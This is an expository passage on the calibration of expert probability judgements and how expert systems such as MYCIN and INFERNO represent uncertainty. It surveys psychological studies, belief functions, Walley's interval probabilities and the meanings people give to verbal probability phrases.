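Measuring one person's calibration takes many answers. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a forecaster who says 0.2 when she ought to say 0.35, and 0.8 when she ought to say 0.7. On a test of 100 questions, she could have up to a 50% chance of looking perfectly calibrated. Researchers usually pooled many people's answers for this reason, so most of the results below describe groups, and individuals may be much better or worse.

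### Weather forecasters

Weather forecasters have the best record. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, reported on 1,951 predictions that he had weighted by how certain he was. Those he had marked as almost certain came true 98.5% of the time, those with "normal probability" 93.8%, and the doubtful ones 78.7%. In 1951 eight American forecasters in Salt Lake City gave numerical probabilities in 1,095 forecasts of rain or snow, and their probabilities were too high over most of the scale. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that the forecasters were hedging, because the public forgives a forecaster more easily for predicting rain that doesn't come than for failing to predict rain that does.

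From 1965 the national weather service included a probability of rain in its public forecasts across the country, and the results improved. From April 1967 to March 1968, forecasts for the period immediately ahead differed from the actual frequency of rain by an average of only 0.03, and forecasts for two periods later by 0.05. Each average comes from more than 16,800 forecasts. Murphy attributed the improvement to the forecasters' growing experience with probabilities and to the use of real forecasts instead of experiments. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from everyday and experimental forecasts that forecasters can state such probabilities reliably.

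Weather forecasters answer the same question every day and learn the answer within a day or two, which few other experts do. Working as a forecaster is not enough to ensure good calibration, however, since participants in a 1971 forecasting experiment run by Staël von Holstein gave poorly calibrated probabilities for temperature and rainfall.

The forecasters also had an almost precisely defined event. In Hartford, Connecticut, it was unclear whether they had meant to count a trace of rain, less than a hundredth of an inch, as rain, so Winkler and Murphy scored the forecasts both ways. With traces counted, calibration was very good for six-hour periods, but the probabilities for twelve-hour periods were too low. Without traces, calibration was very good for twelve-hour periods, but the probabilities for six-hour periods were too high. Some conclusions in expert systems are much vaguer than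 rain. MYCIN had a rule about whether an organism was associated with "significant disease", and nobody could check the 0.9 in that rule without first deciding which diseases were significant.

### Physicians

Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1981), in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, studied physicians at an outpatient clinic treating patients who might have pneumonia. The physicians overestimated the probability of pneumonia, but they were sensitive to how much more strongly some symptoms predict it than others. They also appeared to take proper account of how common the disease was. These results are fairly encouraging for a system like MYCIN, whose rules depended on experts' ability to compare the strength of different pieces of evidence.

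The overestimates may reflect caution rather than plain error. Missing a case of pneumonia is usually worse than treating a patient who doesn't have it, so a doctor may lean towards the higher number. The Salt Lake City forecasters seem to have leaned towards rain in a similar way, and MYCIN's team deliberately did the same with *Pseudomonas*.

In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021), American practitioners read descriptions of four common primary care situations and estimated the probability of disease before and after a test. Experienced physicians, doctors in training, nurse practitioners and physician assistants all gave higher estimates than the medical literature supports. The radiology news site AuntMinnie gives the experienced physicians' figures in *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says*. These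 physicians put the probability of pneumonia at 95% after a positive x-ray, where the evidence supports 46% to 65%, and at 50% after a negative one, where it supports 10% to 19%. They put the probability of breast cancer at 50% after a positive mammogram, where the evidence supports 3% to 9%.

In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 414 family physicians in Istanbul gave a median estimate of 10% for the probability of breast cancer before any test, about fifty times the correct figure of 0.2%. They judged written cases, which leave out much of what a doctor would see in a patient. The correct figure is also an estimate, based on published rates, but errors in those rates are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

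In *Interpretation of results of PCR and B-D-glucan*, researchers interviewed 25 intensive-care physicians about *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems. Five of them had published or lectured on the disease. Both experts and non-experts overestimated how common the infection was, by a median of 16 percentage points. After the researchers presented their data on how often it occurred, the overestimate fell to 2 points. The doctors may only have been repeating what they had just heard, but the result suggests that much of the error came from not knowing a frequency that could have been looked up.

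Badly calibrated estimates can still contain useful information. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* compares the predictions of scientists in charge of trials with the results. On average, they gave their trials a 72% chance of finishing on time, but 13% did. They gave a 60% chance of reaching the trial's main scientific goal, and 43% reached it. Answering 50% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.25. The scientists scored 0.52 for finishing on time, about twice as bad, and 0.25 for the scientific goal. Yet their discrimination on the scientific goal was 0.77, the same as that of the invented Bell and Cole, so they could tell promising trials from unpromising ones even though they were too hopeful about both.

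Doctors also have trouble combining probabilities. Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin (2022), in *Analysis of Physicians' Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome*, asked 215 physicians about an outcome that required two independent events. The outcome cannot be more probable than either event, but 78.1% of the physicians rated it more probable than at least one of them. This is a reason for system builders to ask experts about each event separately and let the program multiply the probabilities. The separate estimates can still be wrong, though. If an expert says 0.9 for each of three independent events whose true probability is 0.6, the program arrives at 0.73 instead of 0.22.

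### Confidence and ranges

Laboratory experiments, mostly with students, show that calibration depends heavily on how hard the questions are. On questions with two possible answers, people tend to be overconfident when the questions are hard and underconfident when they are easy. They lower their probability estimates on hard questions, but not enough. Special knowledge did not improve calibration except by making more questions easy. When graduate students in psychology answered 50 questions on psychology and 50 on general knowledge, they got 76% right on both and were about equally well calibrated.

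More information can make experts more overconfident. In *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, Plous describes a 1965 experiment in which Stuart Oskamp gave eight clinical psychologists, 18 graduate students and six undergraduates a man's case history in four parts. After each part they answered the same questions about the man's personality, choosing from five options. After the first part they were right 26% of the time and put their chance of being right at 33%. Their confidence rose with each part, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. The psychologists did no better than the students.

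The results are worst when people give ranges for unknown quantities, such as the length of the Nile. In the usual experiment, people choose a low and a high value so that the true value has a 1% chance of being below the range and a 1% chance of being above it. If they are well calibrated, 2% of the true values should fall outside their ranges. In the experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, 20% to 50% usually did. Plous gives an average of 32% from the 1982 version of the review, which covers nearly 15,000 judgements.

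Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa gave students at Harvard Business School four versions of this task in 1969. The first group gave a 98% range, and 46% of the true values fell outside it. The second gave a range that should have missed only one value in 500, and 40% fell outside. The third gave the smallest and largest values they thought possible, and 47% fell outside. The fourth gave "astonishingly" low and high values, and 38% fell outside. The degree of certainty requested made little difference to how often the ranges missed the true value.

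Ignorance does not seem to be the only reason people's ranges are too narrow. In a 1973 experiment by Thomas Brown, 31 people estimated ranges for quantities such as the next level of the consumer price index, with years of past figures in front of them. For 11 of the 14 questions, a range from the lowest to the highest past figure would have included the true value. Yet 42% of the true values fell outside the ranges people gave.

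Moore and Healy, in *Trouble With Overconfidence*, separate three faults that researchers had all called overconfidence. People may overestimate how well they did, overestimate how well they did compared with others, or be too sure that their beliefs are accurate. Moore and Healy call the last of these overprecision and find it more persistent than the other two. It is the closest concept to false precision in the psychological literature, but a range of 6,000 to 6,200 km for the Nile is too exact about the length of a river, whereas the critics of expert systems objected that 0.7 was too exact about a degree of belief. The finding still suggests that experts asked for ranges of probability may make those too narrow as well.

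### What the interviewer changes

Tversky and Kahneman explain the narrow ranges by anchoring. People asked for a range start from a best guess, move up and down from it, and stop too soon. If this is right, the order and form of the questions should matter, and they do. In a 1975 experiment, David Seaver, Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards asked some people for values that matched given probabilities, as in the usual range task, and others for probabilities that matched given values, such as the probability that Canada had more than 25 million people in 1973. With the first method, 34% of the true values fell outside the 98% range, and with the second only 5% did.

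Judith Selvidge found that the order of questions mattered too. When she asked for the middle values before the extremes, 8% of the true values fell outside the 98% range, compared with 16% when she asked for the extremes first. This does not fit the anchoring explanation very well, since starting from the middle should strengthen the pull of the best guess. Advice meant to improve estimates can also fail. Hession and McCarthy told their subjects to check that the middle part of their range held half of the probability. Most who checked made that part narrower, and 47% of the true values fell outside the 98% range.

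A person's answers to two forms of the same question can conflict. Gordon Pitz asked six people to divide the possible values of a quantity into three equally likely parts. A few days later he offered them bets on those parts. By their own estimates the three bets were equally good, but they strongly preferred to bet on the middle part. This suggests that they thought its probability was more than a third, although in the experiments people's middle parts contained the true value less than a third of the time. Real stakes do not eliminate overconfidence. Plous describes an experiment in which 13 of 19 people agreed to bet on answers that they had rated at 50 to 1 or better. People were wrong on 12% of such answers, about six times the error rate implied by odds of 50 to 1.

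The direction of the question also matters. Tversky and Kahneman found that people reason more confidently from cause to effect than from effect to cause. A doctor who has treated many patients with pneumonia has a fair idea of how many had a fever. To estimate how many feverish patients have pneumonia, she also needs the other figures in Bayes' theorem. The estimates after a positive mammogram show how wrong such estimates can be. Most of MYCIN's rules ran in this harder direction, from findings to a disease.

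Henrion, Breese and Horvitz (1991), in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, recommend breaking a hard judgement into simpler ones and combining the answers using probability theory. They regard the biases in unaided judgement as the reason to use such aids, just as people use calculators because they are weak at mental arithmetic. The experts still make judgements, but the interviewer can choose the kinds of question that people answer best.

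### Training, feedback and protocols

People can learn to be better calibrated, at least on the task they practise. Joe and Pauline Adams had 14 people judge whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and say how sure they were. After each of five sessions they showed each person how often their answers at each level of confidence had been right. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank by 48% on average. In a control group of six, who did not see these results, it grew by 36%.

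In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people much more training, with 11 sessions of 200 judgements each and detailed feedback after every session. Almost all the improvement came right after the first feedback, and a second experiment with three sessions gave the same pattern. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the people used probabilities quite well on some tasks before any training. The 1981 version of the review concluded that training improves calibration only to a limited extent.

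Training also improves ranges, but they remain too narrow. A 98% range should miss the true value 2% of the time. After Alpert and Raiffa explained the results to their students and urged them to widen their ranges, the share of true values outside the 98% range fell from 39% to 23% in two groups and from 21% to 9% in a third. Among 22 students trained by Schaefer and Borcherding, the share fell from 39% to 12% over four sessions.

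People can become better calibrated without learning more about the subject. In 1962 Oskamp trained two groups of undergraduates to judge from personality-test profiles whether hospital patients were psychiatric or medical cases. He taught one group simple rules for telling them apart, and its accuracy rose from 67% to 73% while its average confidence stayed at 78%. He gave the other group feedback on its calibration, and its confidence fell from 78% to 74% while its accuracy stayed at 68%. Both groups ended up better calibrated, but only the first had learnt anything about the patients. A trainee who cared only about calibration could simply give the overall average every time.

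Seeing outcomes is often not enough to improve an expert's estimates. One expert predicted the attendance at 175 film showings over more than a year and learnt the true figure each time, but showed signs of improvement only in the first few days. Memory may be part of the reason. Fischhoff and Beyth asked Israeli students to estimate the probabilities of possible results of President Nixon's trips to China and Russia before he went. Afterwards, the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the things that happened, and lower ones to the things that didn't. People who misremember their estimates this way have fewer surprises to learn from unless they keep a written record.

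In a three-year forecasting tournament on world politics, thousands of people predicted the outcomes of hundreds of events under rules designed to help them forecast well. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3%. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025), a practical guide for decision-makers, argues that calibration can be trained. It gives weather forecasters, bridge players and "superforecasters", the best performers in such tournaments, as examples of well-calibrated people, and compares calibration to physical fitness, which people build through habit. The experiments support the claim that calibration can be trained, but the comparison with fitness suits the weather forecasters better than it suits Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's subjects, who learnt nearly everything from their first feedback and could not apply it to every kind of task.

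A structured elicitation protocol is a fixed procedure for interviewing experts that is meant to apply these lessons. The experiments suggest that the interviewer should define the event so that anyone can tell later whether it happened, give the expert any known frequencies before asking for an estimate, and ask for the probability of a stated value rather than for a range. Some protocols also test several experts on questions whose answers the interviewer knows, and give more weight to those who do well. This can help if the test questions resemble the real ones, but a short test can easily pick the wrong expert, as shown by the simulated forecaster who could pass for perfect on 100 questions.

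MYCIN's experts used trial cases to correct their rules. This feedback improved the program's advice, but the experts could not learn from it how often conclusions they had rated at 0.7 were true.

### Wrong numbers and over-exact numbers

Poor calibration shows that numbers are wrong, and a number can be wrong without being too exact. Dr Cole's 90% is wrong, but the patients he rates at 90% do have pneumonia more often than those he rates at 70%, and those have it more often than the ones he rates at 30%. The differences between his numbers are real. If he had used words instead and called the last group "almost certain" to have pneumonia, he would have misled people just as much. (Whether experts in general judge more accurately in words than in numbers is a separate question.)

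A builder who has Cole's record could correct him by reading 90% as 60%, 70% as 40% and 30% as 10%. Lichtenstein and colleagues doubt that this is a good general solution. If Cole gives a patient a 70% chance of pneumonia, he implies a 30% chance of no pneumonia, and the same correction turns these into 40% and 10%, which don't add up to 100%. The statistician Leonard Savage also warned that an expert who suspects someone is adjusting his numbers may start adjusting them first.

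An expert's estimates are too precise when the differences between them don't correspond to differences in the world. Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Lichtenstein found this when they asked people which of two causes of death was more common, and what odds they would give on being right. Accuracy rose with the odds up to about 3 to 1, but hardly rose between there and 100 to 1. Answers given odds of 100 to 1 were right 73% of the time, which is close to what odds of 3 to 1 imply. In another experiment, people judged whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. They were right 53% of the time, with an average confidence of 68%, and their more confident answers were no more likely to be right. This evidence led the 1976 review to conclude that people "act as though they can make much finer distinctions" than they can. The review also raised the possibility of limiting forecasters to a few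 permitted answers, such as 0.5, 0.75 and 0.99.

The weather forecasters pass the same test. They mostly gave probabilities in steps of a tenth, and it rained more often at each higher step. That justifies distinguishing 0.6 from 0.7, but their records were too coarse to test a distinction between 0.70 and 0.72. Most experts probably fall somewhere between the forecasters and the people who judged the drawings, and a builder can find out where only by checking an expert's estimates against outcomes.

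Unstable estimates can be hard to tell apart from overconfident ones. Suppose that 60% of a certain type of patient have pneumonia, and that a doctor says 50% on some days and 70% on others, depending on her mood. She is right on average, but 60% of her patients have pneumonia whichever number she gives, so she looks overconfident at 70% and underconfident at 50%. Some of the overconfidence researchers have measured may be this kind of instability.

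Wallsten and Budescu (1995), in *A review of human linguistic probability processing*, point out that when people give different probabilities on different occasions, researchers can't tell how much of the difference is error and how much is vagueness. They assume that nearly all opinions about probability are vague, and that people narrow them to a single number only when a task requires it. In their words, "one can have imprecise opinions but cannot take imprecise actions". They present this as a reasonable assumption, not a finding.

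When an expert's answers to the same question vary, the system builder's best response depends on whether she has a definite opinion. If she does and reports it carelessly, the average of many answers will come close to it, and a second decimal place might eventually be justified. If her opinion is no more definite than "somewhere between 0.6 and 0.8", the average will still settle near 0.7, but more answers will only fix the middle of her range more exactly. A rough test is to show her a wheel of chance with part of its face painted red and ask her several times for the probability that it lands on red. The exact answer is in plain view, so the scatter in her answers is mostly error. If her answers about pneumonia scatter much more widely, she probably has no exact probability of pneumonia in mind.

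## Probability intervals and belief functions

A doctor who can only place a probability "somewhere between 0.6 and 0.8" could give that range, and the program could store both numbers. Ranges are attractive partly because they distinguish ignorance from balanced evidence. Quinlan (1982) pointed out in *INFERNO* that a probability of 0.5 might mean 0.5 give or take 0.001, or 0.5 give or take 0.3. The coin with 10,000 recorded tosses might have a range of 0.49 to 0.51, and the magician's untested coin a range of 0.1 to 0.9.

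The range also represents the evidence for a claim separately from the evidence against it. The lower end is the support for the claim, and 1 minus the upper end is the support for its denial. MYCIN's expert, who held that three findings supported streptococcus to the degree 0.7 and did not count against it at all, could have given streptococcus a range of 0.7 to 1.

### Belief functions

Arthur Dempster worked out a theory of such ranges in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer extended it in a book in 1976. Shafer (2016) illustrates the idea in *Probability judgement* with a friend, Betty, who tells him that a limb has fallen on his car. He thinks there is a 0.9 probability that she is reliable, in which case a limb has fallen. She may still be right if she is unreliable, so the other 0.1 is not evidence that no limb fell. Her report justifies a belief of 0.9 that a limb fell and a belief of 0 that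 none did.

Gordon and Shortliffe, in *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, a chapter of the MYCIN book, apply the theory to a patient with jaundice. In their simplified example, the cause is hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones or pancreatic cancer. A finding supports a cause inside the liver (hepatitis or cirrhosis) to the degree 0.6, but does not favour either disease. The theory assigns 0.6 to the pair and leaves the other 0.4 uncommitted by assigning it to all four causes together. With exact probabilities, the 0.4 would have to go to gallstones and cancer, although the finding does not point to them.

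The *belief* in a claim is the sum of the shares that guarantee it, and its *plausibility* is 1 minus the belief in its denial. A cause inside the liver therefore has a belief of 0.6 and a plausibility of 1. Hepatitis alone has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, because the finding supports neither hepatitis nor its absence.

Suppose a second, independent finding supports a cause inside the liver to the degree 0.5. The claim lacks support only if both findings are unreliable, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the belief rises to 0.8 and the plausibility stays at 1. MYCIN's formula gives the same result, 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8. Gordon and Shortliffe note that the two methods always agree when all the evidence supports the same hypothesis.

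The methods differ when findings support different claims. In one of Gordon and Shortliffe's examples, the second finding instead counts against hepatitis to the degree 0.7, which means it supports the other three causes. Dempster's rule multiplies the shares and assigns each product to the causes that fit both findings.

| | Not hepatitis (0.7) | Uncommitted (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the liver (0.6) | Cirrhosis: 0.42 | Hepatitis or cirrhosis: 0.18 |
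| Uncommitted (0.4) | Cirrhosis, gallstones or cancer: 0.28 | Any of the four: 0.12 |

Cirrhosis gets a belief of 0.42, although neither finding singled it out, and the plausibility of hepatitis falls to 0.3.

Sometimes two pieces of evidence contradict each other. Suppose that Sally, whom Shafer also considers 0.9 reliable, says that no limb fell. She and Betty cannot both be reliable, so Dempster's rule discards the 0.81 probability that they are and scales up the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. The belief that a limb fell and the belief that none did each become 9/19, so the range for the fallen limb is 0.47 to 0.53. With no witnesses, it would be 0 to 1. A single probability estimate might well be 0.5 in both cases.

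All this depends on the evidence being independent. If Betty and Sally both say they heard a burglar, they may have heard the same dog. Shafer says that their reports cannot be combined directly, and that one should treat whether there was a dog as a separate question with its own evidence.

Walley (1996) argues in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems* that the condition is stricter than it looks and that Dempster's rule can give badly wrong results without it. In his example, a whole number from 1 to 10,000 is generated. With probability 0.99 it comes from a normal process in which every number is equally likely, and with probability 0.01 it comes from another source about which nothing is known. Whichever number appears, Dempster's rule then lowers the probability that it came from the normal process from 0.99 to below 0.01. This happens because the rule treats the unknown source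 as if it had been certain to produce that number, while the normal process had only one chance in 10,000 of doing so. Anyone who knew that a person would follow the rule could make a certain profit by betting with them against the normal process before the draw and on it afterwards.

Belief functions can also require many numbers. In *Responses to "An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty"* by Clark, Baldwin and colleagues, John Lemmer calculated that ten mutually exclusive possibilities need 10 numbers in probability theory and 1,024 for a full belief function, one for each set of possibilities. He thought that experts would find these numbers harder to supply than probabilities because their meaning is less intuitive. In practice an expert may need to give only one number per finding, as in the jaundice example. People can at least attempt such judgements. In *The application of Dempster-Shafer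 theory demonstrated with justification provided by legal evidence*, Curley (2007) had them use belief functions to express how far one to three pieces of evidence supported a claim in hypothetical legal cases.

Belief functions still require exact numbers. An expert can leave 0.4 of their belief uncommitted, but one who hesitates between 0.5 and 0.7 must still choose a single number, such as 0.6. Walley calls it "somewhat ironic" that a theory of imprecise probabilities should need precise assessments. Belief functions are more useful for separating ignorance from disbelief than for avoiding false precision.

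### INFERNO

Quinlan, working at the RAND Corporation, designed the program INFERNO so that its conclusions would follow from its inputs without hidden assumptions. Other systems usually assumed, often wrongly, that separate pieces of evidence were independent in some sense. INFERNO assumes nothing about how facts are related unless the user states it. For each statement, it keeps a minimum probability that the statement is true and a minimum probability that it is false. Both start at 0, so the probability that the statement is true can initially lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and new information can only narrow that range.

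Suppose a rule has two conditions with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7. The first fails in 20% of cases and the second in 30%, so one or both fail in at most 50% of cases. Both therefore hold in at least 50% of cases, and in no more than 70%. INFERNO records this as a range of 0.5 to 0.7. MYCIN takes the lower of the two probabilities, 0.7, which is the top of that range. Multiplying them gives 0.56, which is correct if the conditions are independent, and a user who knows they are can specify this in INFERNO.

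INFERNO also checks whether its inputs contradict one another. If a condition has a probability of 0.9 and a rule gives its conclusion a probability of at least 0.8 whenever the condition holds, the conclusion's probability must be at least 0.72. If the user also enters a maximum of 0.5 for the conclusion, INFERNO marks the conflict and suggests repairs. The user could raise the 0.5 to 0.72, weaken the rule from 0.8 to 0.556, or lower the condition's probability from 0.9 to 0.625. INFERNO lists the repairs in order of how much they change the numbers, starting with the smallest change, because Quinlan expected users to accept small changes more readily.

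Quinlan tried INFERNO on a case from AL/X, an expert system for diagnosing faults on oil rigs. AL/X had asked the user whether a test showed a problem with a pressure controller, and the user had answered −4 on a scale from −5 (false) to 5 (true). AL/X turned this into a probability of 0.0002, because such a test result was rare to begin with. INFERNO treated this figure as 0, found that it contradicted the other evidence, and suggested raising it to 0.204. Quinlan found this plausible, since the user's answer had not been definite and only the conversion had made it look almost certain.

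After the repair, INFERNO gave the main suspected cause, a closed inlet valve, a probability between 0.802 and 0.883, while AL/X gave 0.909. Both results supported the same diagnosis. This single case does not show that ranges improve decisions, but the consistency check exposed an overly precise input that AL/X had accepted.

### Walley's lower and upper probabilities

Quinlan treated a range as limits on an unknown exact probability. Walley, a mathematician at the University of Western Australia, thinks there is usually no such exact probability. He defines the two ends of the range by the prices at which a person will buy or sell a bet. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a claim is true. A person whose lower probability is 0.6 will buy the ticket for any price below 60 cents, and if her upper probability is 0.8, she will sell it for any price above 80 cents. Between those prices she need not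 do either, a freedom Elga argues against.

The user can begin with verbal judgements instead of numbers. In one of Walley's examples, a football fan judges that the home team will probably not win, that a win is more probable than a draw, and that a draw is more probable than a loss. Walley takes "probably" to mean a probability of at least one half. The program then finds every set of probabilities that fits these judgements and gives the lowest and highest value for each result: 1/3 to 1/2 for a win, 1/4 to 1/2 for a draw, and 0 to 1/3 for a loss.

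A common way to choose exact probabilities is to take the most evenly spread ones that fit the judgements. Here that gives each result 1/3, which is also what the method would give for someone who knows nothing about the match.

The program has to store the judgements as well as the three ranges. The ranges alone would allow a probability of 1/3 for a win and 1/2 for a draw, although the fan said that a win was more probable. If the fan learns that the home team did not lose, the probability of a win is 1/2 to 2/3 under the full judgements, but 2/5 to 2/3 under the ranges alone. Walley therefore bases his theory on *lower previsions*. A lower prevision is the highest price a person is willing to pay for a gamble, which can be more complicated than a ticket on one result. For example, it might pay $1 for a win and cost $1 for a draw.

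Walley compared lower previsions with exact probabilities, belief functions and the possibility measures of fuzzy logic. He used six criteria: a clear meaning, the ability to express ignorance and vague judgements, justified rules of calculation, consistency, ease of assessment and manageable computation. Exact probabilities did very well on meaning, calculation and consistency but poorly on vague judgements and ease of assessment. Belief functions and possibility measures could express some kinds of ignorance, but he found their rules for combining evidence poorly justified. He remarked that MYCIN's certainty factors were easy to assess and compute but had no clear meaning. He concluded that only lower previsions were general enough for the most common kinds of uncertainty.

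Walley did not claim to be neutral. The weakness of his theory was practical, since he did not know whether the calculations would be feasible for complex problems with many judgements of independence. He called for comparisons in realistic expert systems.

### Ranges can contradict one another

An expert who gives ranges can still be inconsistent. Suppose she puts the probability of A between 0.6 and 0.8, and the probability of "not A" between 0.3 and 0.5. The two probabilities must add to 1, so her second answer implies that the probability of A is between 0.5 and 0.7. Only 0.6 to 0.7 fits both answers, so the program should narrow A to that range and "not A" to between 0.3 and 0.4.

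If she had put "not A" between 0.5 and 0.7, A would have to lie between 0.3 and 0.5, which does not overlap with 0.6 to 0.8. On Walley's interpretation, she would pay almost 60 cents for a ticket on A and almost 50 cents for a ticket on "not A". Together the tickets would cost her nearly $1.10 and pay exactly $1. Walley's basic test of consistency is that a person's judgements should not commit her to a sure loss like this.

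Ranges make contradictions less common. The geologist in the earlier example put the overall probability of an ore deposit at 0.2, although her other three answers implied 0.31. If she allows 0.05 either way on every answer, her direct answer becomes 0.15 to 0.25 and the other three imply 0.225 to 0.395. The ranges overlap, so the contradiction disappears. If she allows only 0.04, the ranges are still 0.002 apart.

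But the repaired range is 0.225 to 0.25, a quarter as wide as the one she gave. It is narrow because her answers barely overlap, not because she knows much about the deposit, so a reader who saw only the result would probably mistake it for a confident estimate.

### Whether two numbers are harder than one

Bonissone and Decker objected that an interval requires two exact numbers where a point probability requires one. Walley replies that the ends need not be exact. A historian can say that Aristotle lived between 400 and 300 BC without knowing that he was born in 384 and died in 322. Similarly, a doctor can say that a diagnosis has a probability of at least 0.5 without having decided between 0.6 and 0.65. People can also express uncertainty without giving any numbers, as the football fan did.

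This answers the objection if the range is a safe outer limit. It does not help an expert who must state exactly which probabilities she considers reasonable, since she would have to explain why 0.60 is inside the range and 0.59 outside. The program also uses the ends as exact numbers. If doctors start treatment when the lower end reaches 0.6, a patient is treated at 0.60 but not at 0.59. Bonissone and Decker preferred to blur the ends, using the fuzzy numbers that represented their probability phrases.

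Experts must also set the outer limits wide enough to be safe, which people rarely did in the experiments on ranges. A range that is too narrow overstates an expert's knowledge, just as a single number does.

### The cost of caution

Generous ranges, on the other hand, can become too wide to use. Suppose a fact is certain and starts a chain of rules, each of which gives its conclusion a probability of at least 0.9. INFERNO's minimum probability falls to 0.73 after three rules and 0.48 after seven, while the maximum stays at 1 unless other information lowers it. A doctor can learn very little from a range of 0.48 to 1. Walley judged that INFERNO's conclusions were valid but might often be too weak to be useful.

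Walley's own theory can give even weaker conclusions. In the example of the number from 1 to 10,000, the normal process had a probability of exactly 0.99 before the draw. After the draw, Dempster's rule gave it a probability of about 0.01, while Walley's method gives a range from about 0.01 to 1.

Walley discusses a chain of two links, in which B is certain given A, and C is at least 0.999 probable given B. The probability of C given A can still be anything from 0 to 1. For example, every astronaut is a person, and more than 99.9% of people have never been in space, but an astronaut who has just returned from orbit has been there. He defends this wide range because any narrower one would rely on an assumption that the expert has not made and might reject.

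INFERNO avoids this result by applying a rule's strength to every case, whatever else the user learns. Given the rule that a person has probably never been in space, it would keep the 0.999 probability for a returned astronaut and report a contradiction. Its conclusions are guaranteed only if each rule's strength does hold in every case. Walley criticised it for having no way to revise probabilities when new evidence arrives.

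A little more information can narrow a range considerably. In Walley's chain, if A has a probability of at least 0.01 given B, then C has a probability of at least 0.9 given A. Exact methods may make better use of good figures when they are available. Quinlan found INFERNO relatively weak at judging an opponent's poker hand, where some of the starting probabilities can be calculated.

Walley accepted that moderately complex expert systems would need independence assumptions to reach useful conclusions. He recommended that the program state these assumptions and, ideally, calculate its results both with and without them. For the two conditions with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the user would see that the probability of both holding is 0.56 if they are independent and between 0.5 and 0.7 without that assumption, and could tell how much of the precision came from the assumption.

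## What people mean by words such as "likely"

Walley's program took the football fan's "probably" to mean a probability of at least one half. That reading is safe but imprecise, and a system builder who collects words from experts instead of numbers needs to know more exactly what the experts mean by them. Psychologists have studied this for decades, mostly by showing people a list of phrases and asking which number best fits each one.

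The average number people give for a phrase is fairly steady. In *Empirical Scaling of Common Numerical Probabilities Verbal Phrases* (1967), 188 people gave numbers for 41 phrases, averaging 79% for "quite likely" and 11% for "quite unlikely". *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) compared the averages for 52 expressions in 20 studies of students, physicians, science writers and others. Most varied only modestly between studies, though "possible" had distinctly different meanings for different people. Adding "very" roughly halved the distance to the end of the scale, so if "likely" averages 70%, "very likely" should average about 85%.

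But individuals can differ widely while their average stays the same, and a builder usually works with only one or two experts. In 1982 the psychologist Ruth Beyth-Marom asked a group of political forecasters to translate 14 common phrases into numbers. Bonissone and Decker adapted her results for their own short scale of phrases, and their figures show how widely the answers varied.

| Phrase | Middle half of the answers | Middle 80% of the answers |
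|---|---|---|
| Very low chance | 0.10–0.18 | 0.04–0.23 |
| Small chance | 0.22–0.36 | 0.17–0.42 |
| It may | 0.41–0.58 | 0.32–0.65 |
| Likely | 0.53–0.69 | 0.44–0.81 |
| Meaningful chance | 0.63–0.80 | 0.58–0.86 |
| High chance | 0.75–0.87 | 0.71–0.91 |
| Very high chance | 0.87–0.96 | 0.83–0.99 |

On these figures, a fifth of the forecasters put "likely" below 0.44 or above 0.81. They agreed more closely on phrases near the ends of the scale. The forecasters were all professionals at the same organisation, and each was fairly consistent when translating the same phrase again, so carelessness does not explain the differences.

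### The range of one person's word

Asking for the best number hides the possibility that one person's "likely" covers many probabilities. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, measured this with membership functions, which are curves showing how well each probability fits a word. A value of 0 means that the probability doesn't fit the word at all, and 1 means that it fits perfectly. An invented speaker's curve for "likely" might have these values:

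| Probability | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with "likely" | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |

The values measure how well the speaker thinks the word suits each number, not how probable it is that she has that number in mind, so they needn't add up to 1.

To find a person's curve, the experimenters showed her a word and two wheels of chance with different shares of their faces coloured. She said which wheel the word described better, and how much better. After many such comparisons they could calculate the whole curve. Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987) found in *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases* that a quicker method, in which people directly rate how well a word fits a wheel, gave much the same curves.

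People asked for graded answers will produce a graded curve even if the words have no graded meaning for them. The evidence that the curves mean something is that people gave similar answers when asked again, and that the curves predicted other behaviour. *Processing Linguistic Probabilities*, a review by Budescu and Wallsten (1995), describes an experiment in which people chose between two gambles for the same prize. They could see the wheel for one gamble but had only a phrase describing the probability of the other. The experimenters assumed that people turn a phrase into a number by picking one that fits it well enough, most often one of those that fit it best. For nine of the ten people, the predicted and actual frequencies of choice differed by an average of only 0.01.

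Most words cover a wide range of probabilities even for one person. When the experimenters asked for the lowest and highest probability that a phrase could stand for, the typical gap between the two was about 0.1 for "almost impossible" and "almost certain" and more than 0.5 for "possible". In a study by Robert Hamm, 65 people gave the lowest and highest probabilities for 19 phrases. The typical gap was zero only for "absolutely impossible", "toss-up" and "absolutely certain".

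This supports the critics' view that a word is more honest than a number when an expert's opinion is vague. However, people don't take numbers as exact either. Shapiro and Wallsten asked people to mark the highest and lowest meanings of words and numbers on an unnumbered scale. The participants marked ranges for the numbers too, though narrower ones than for the words. A doctor who reads "70%" may well understand "about 70%", but the expert system calculates with exactly 0.7.

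### Different people, different words

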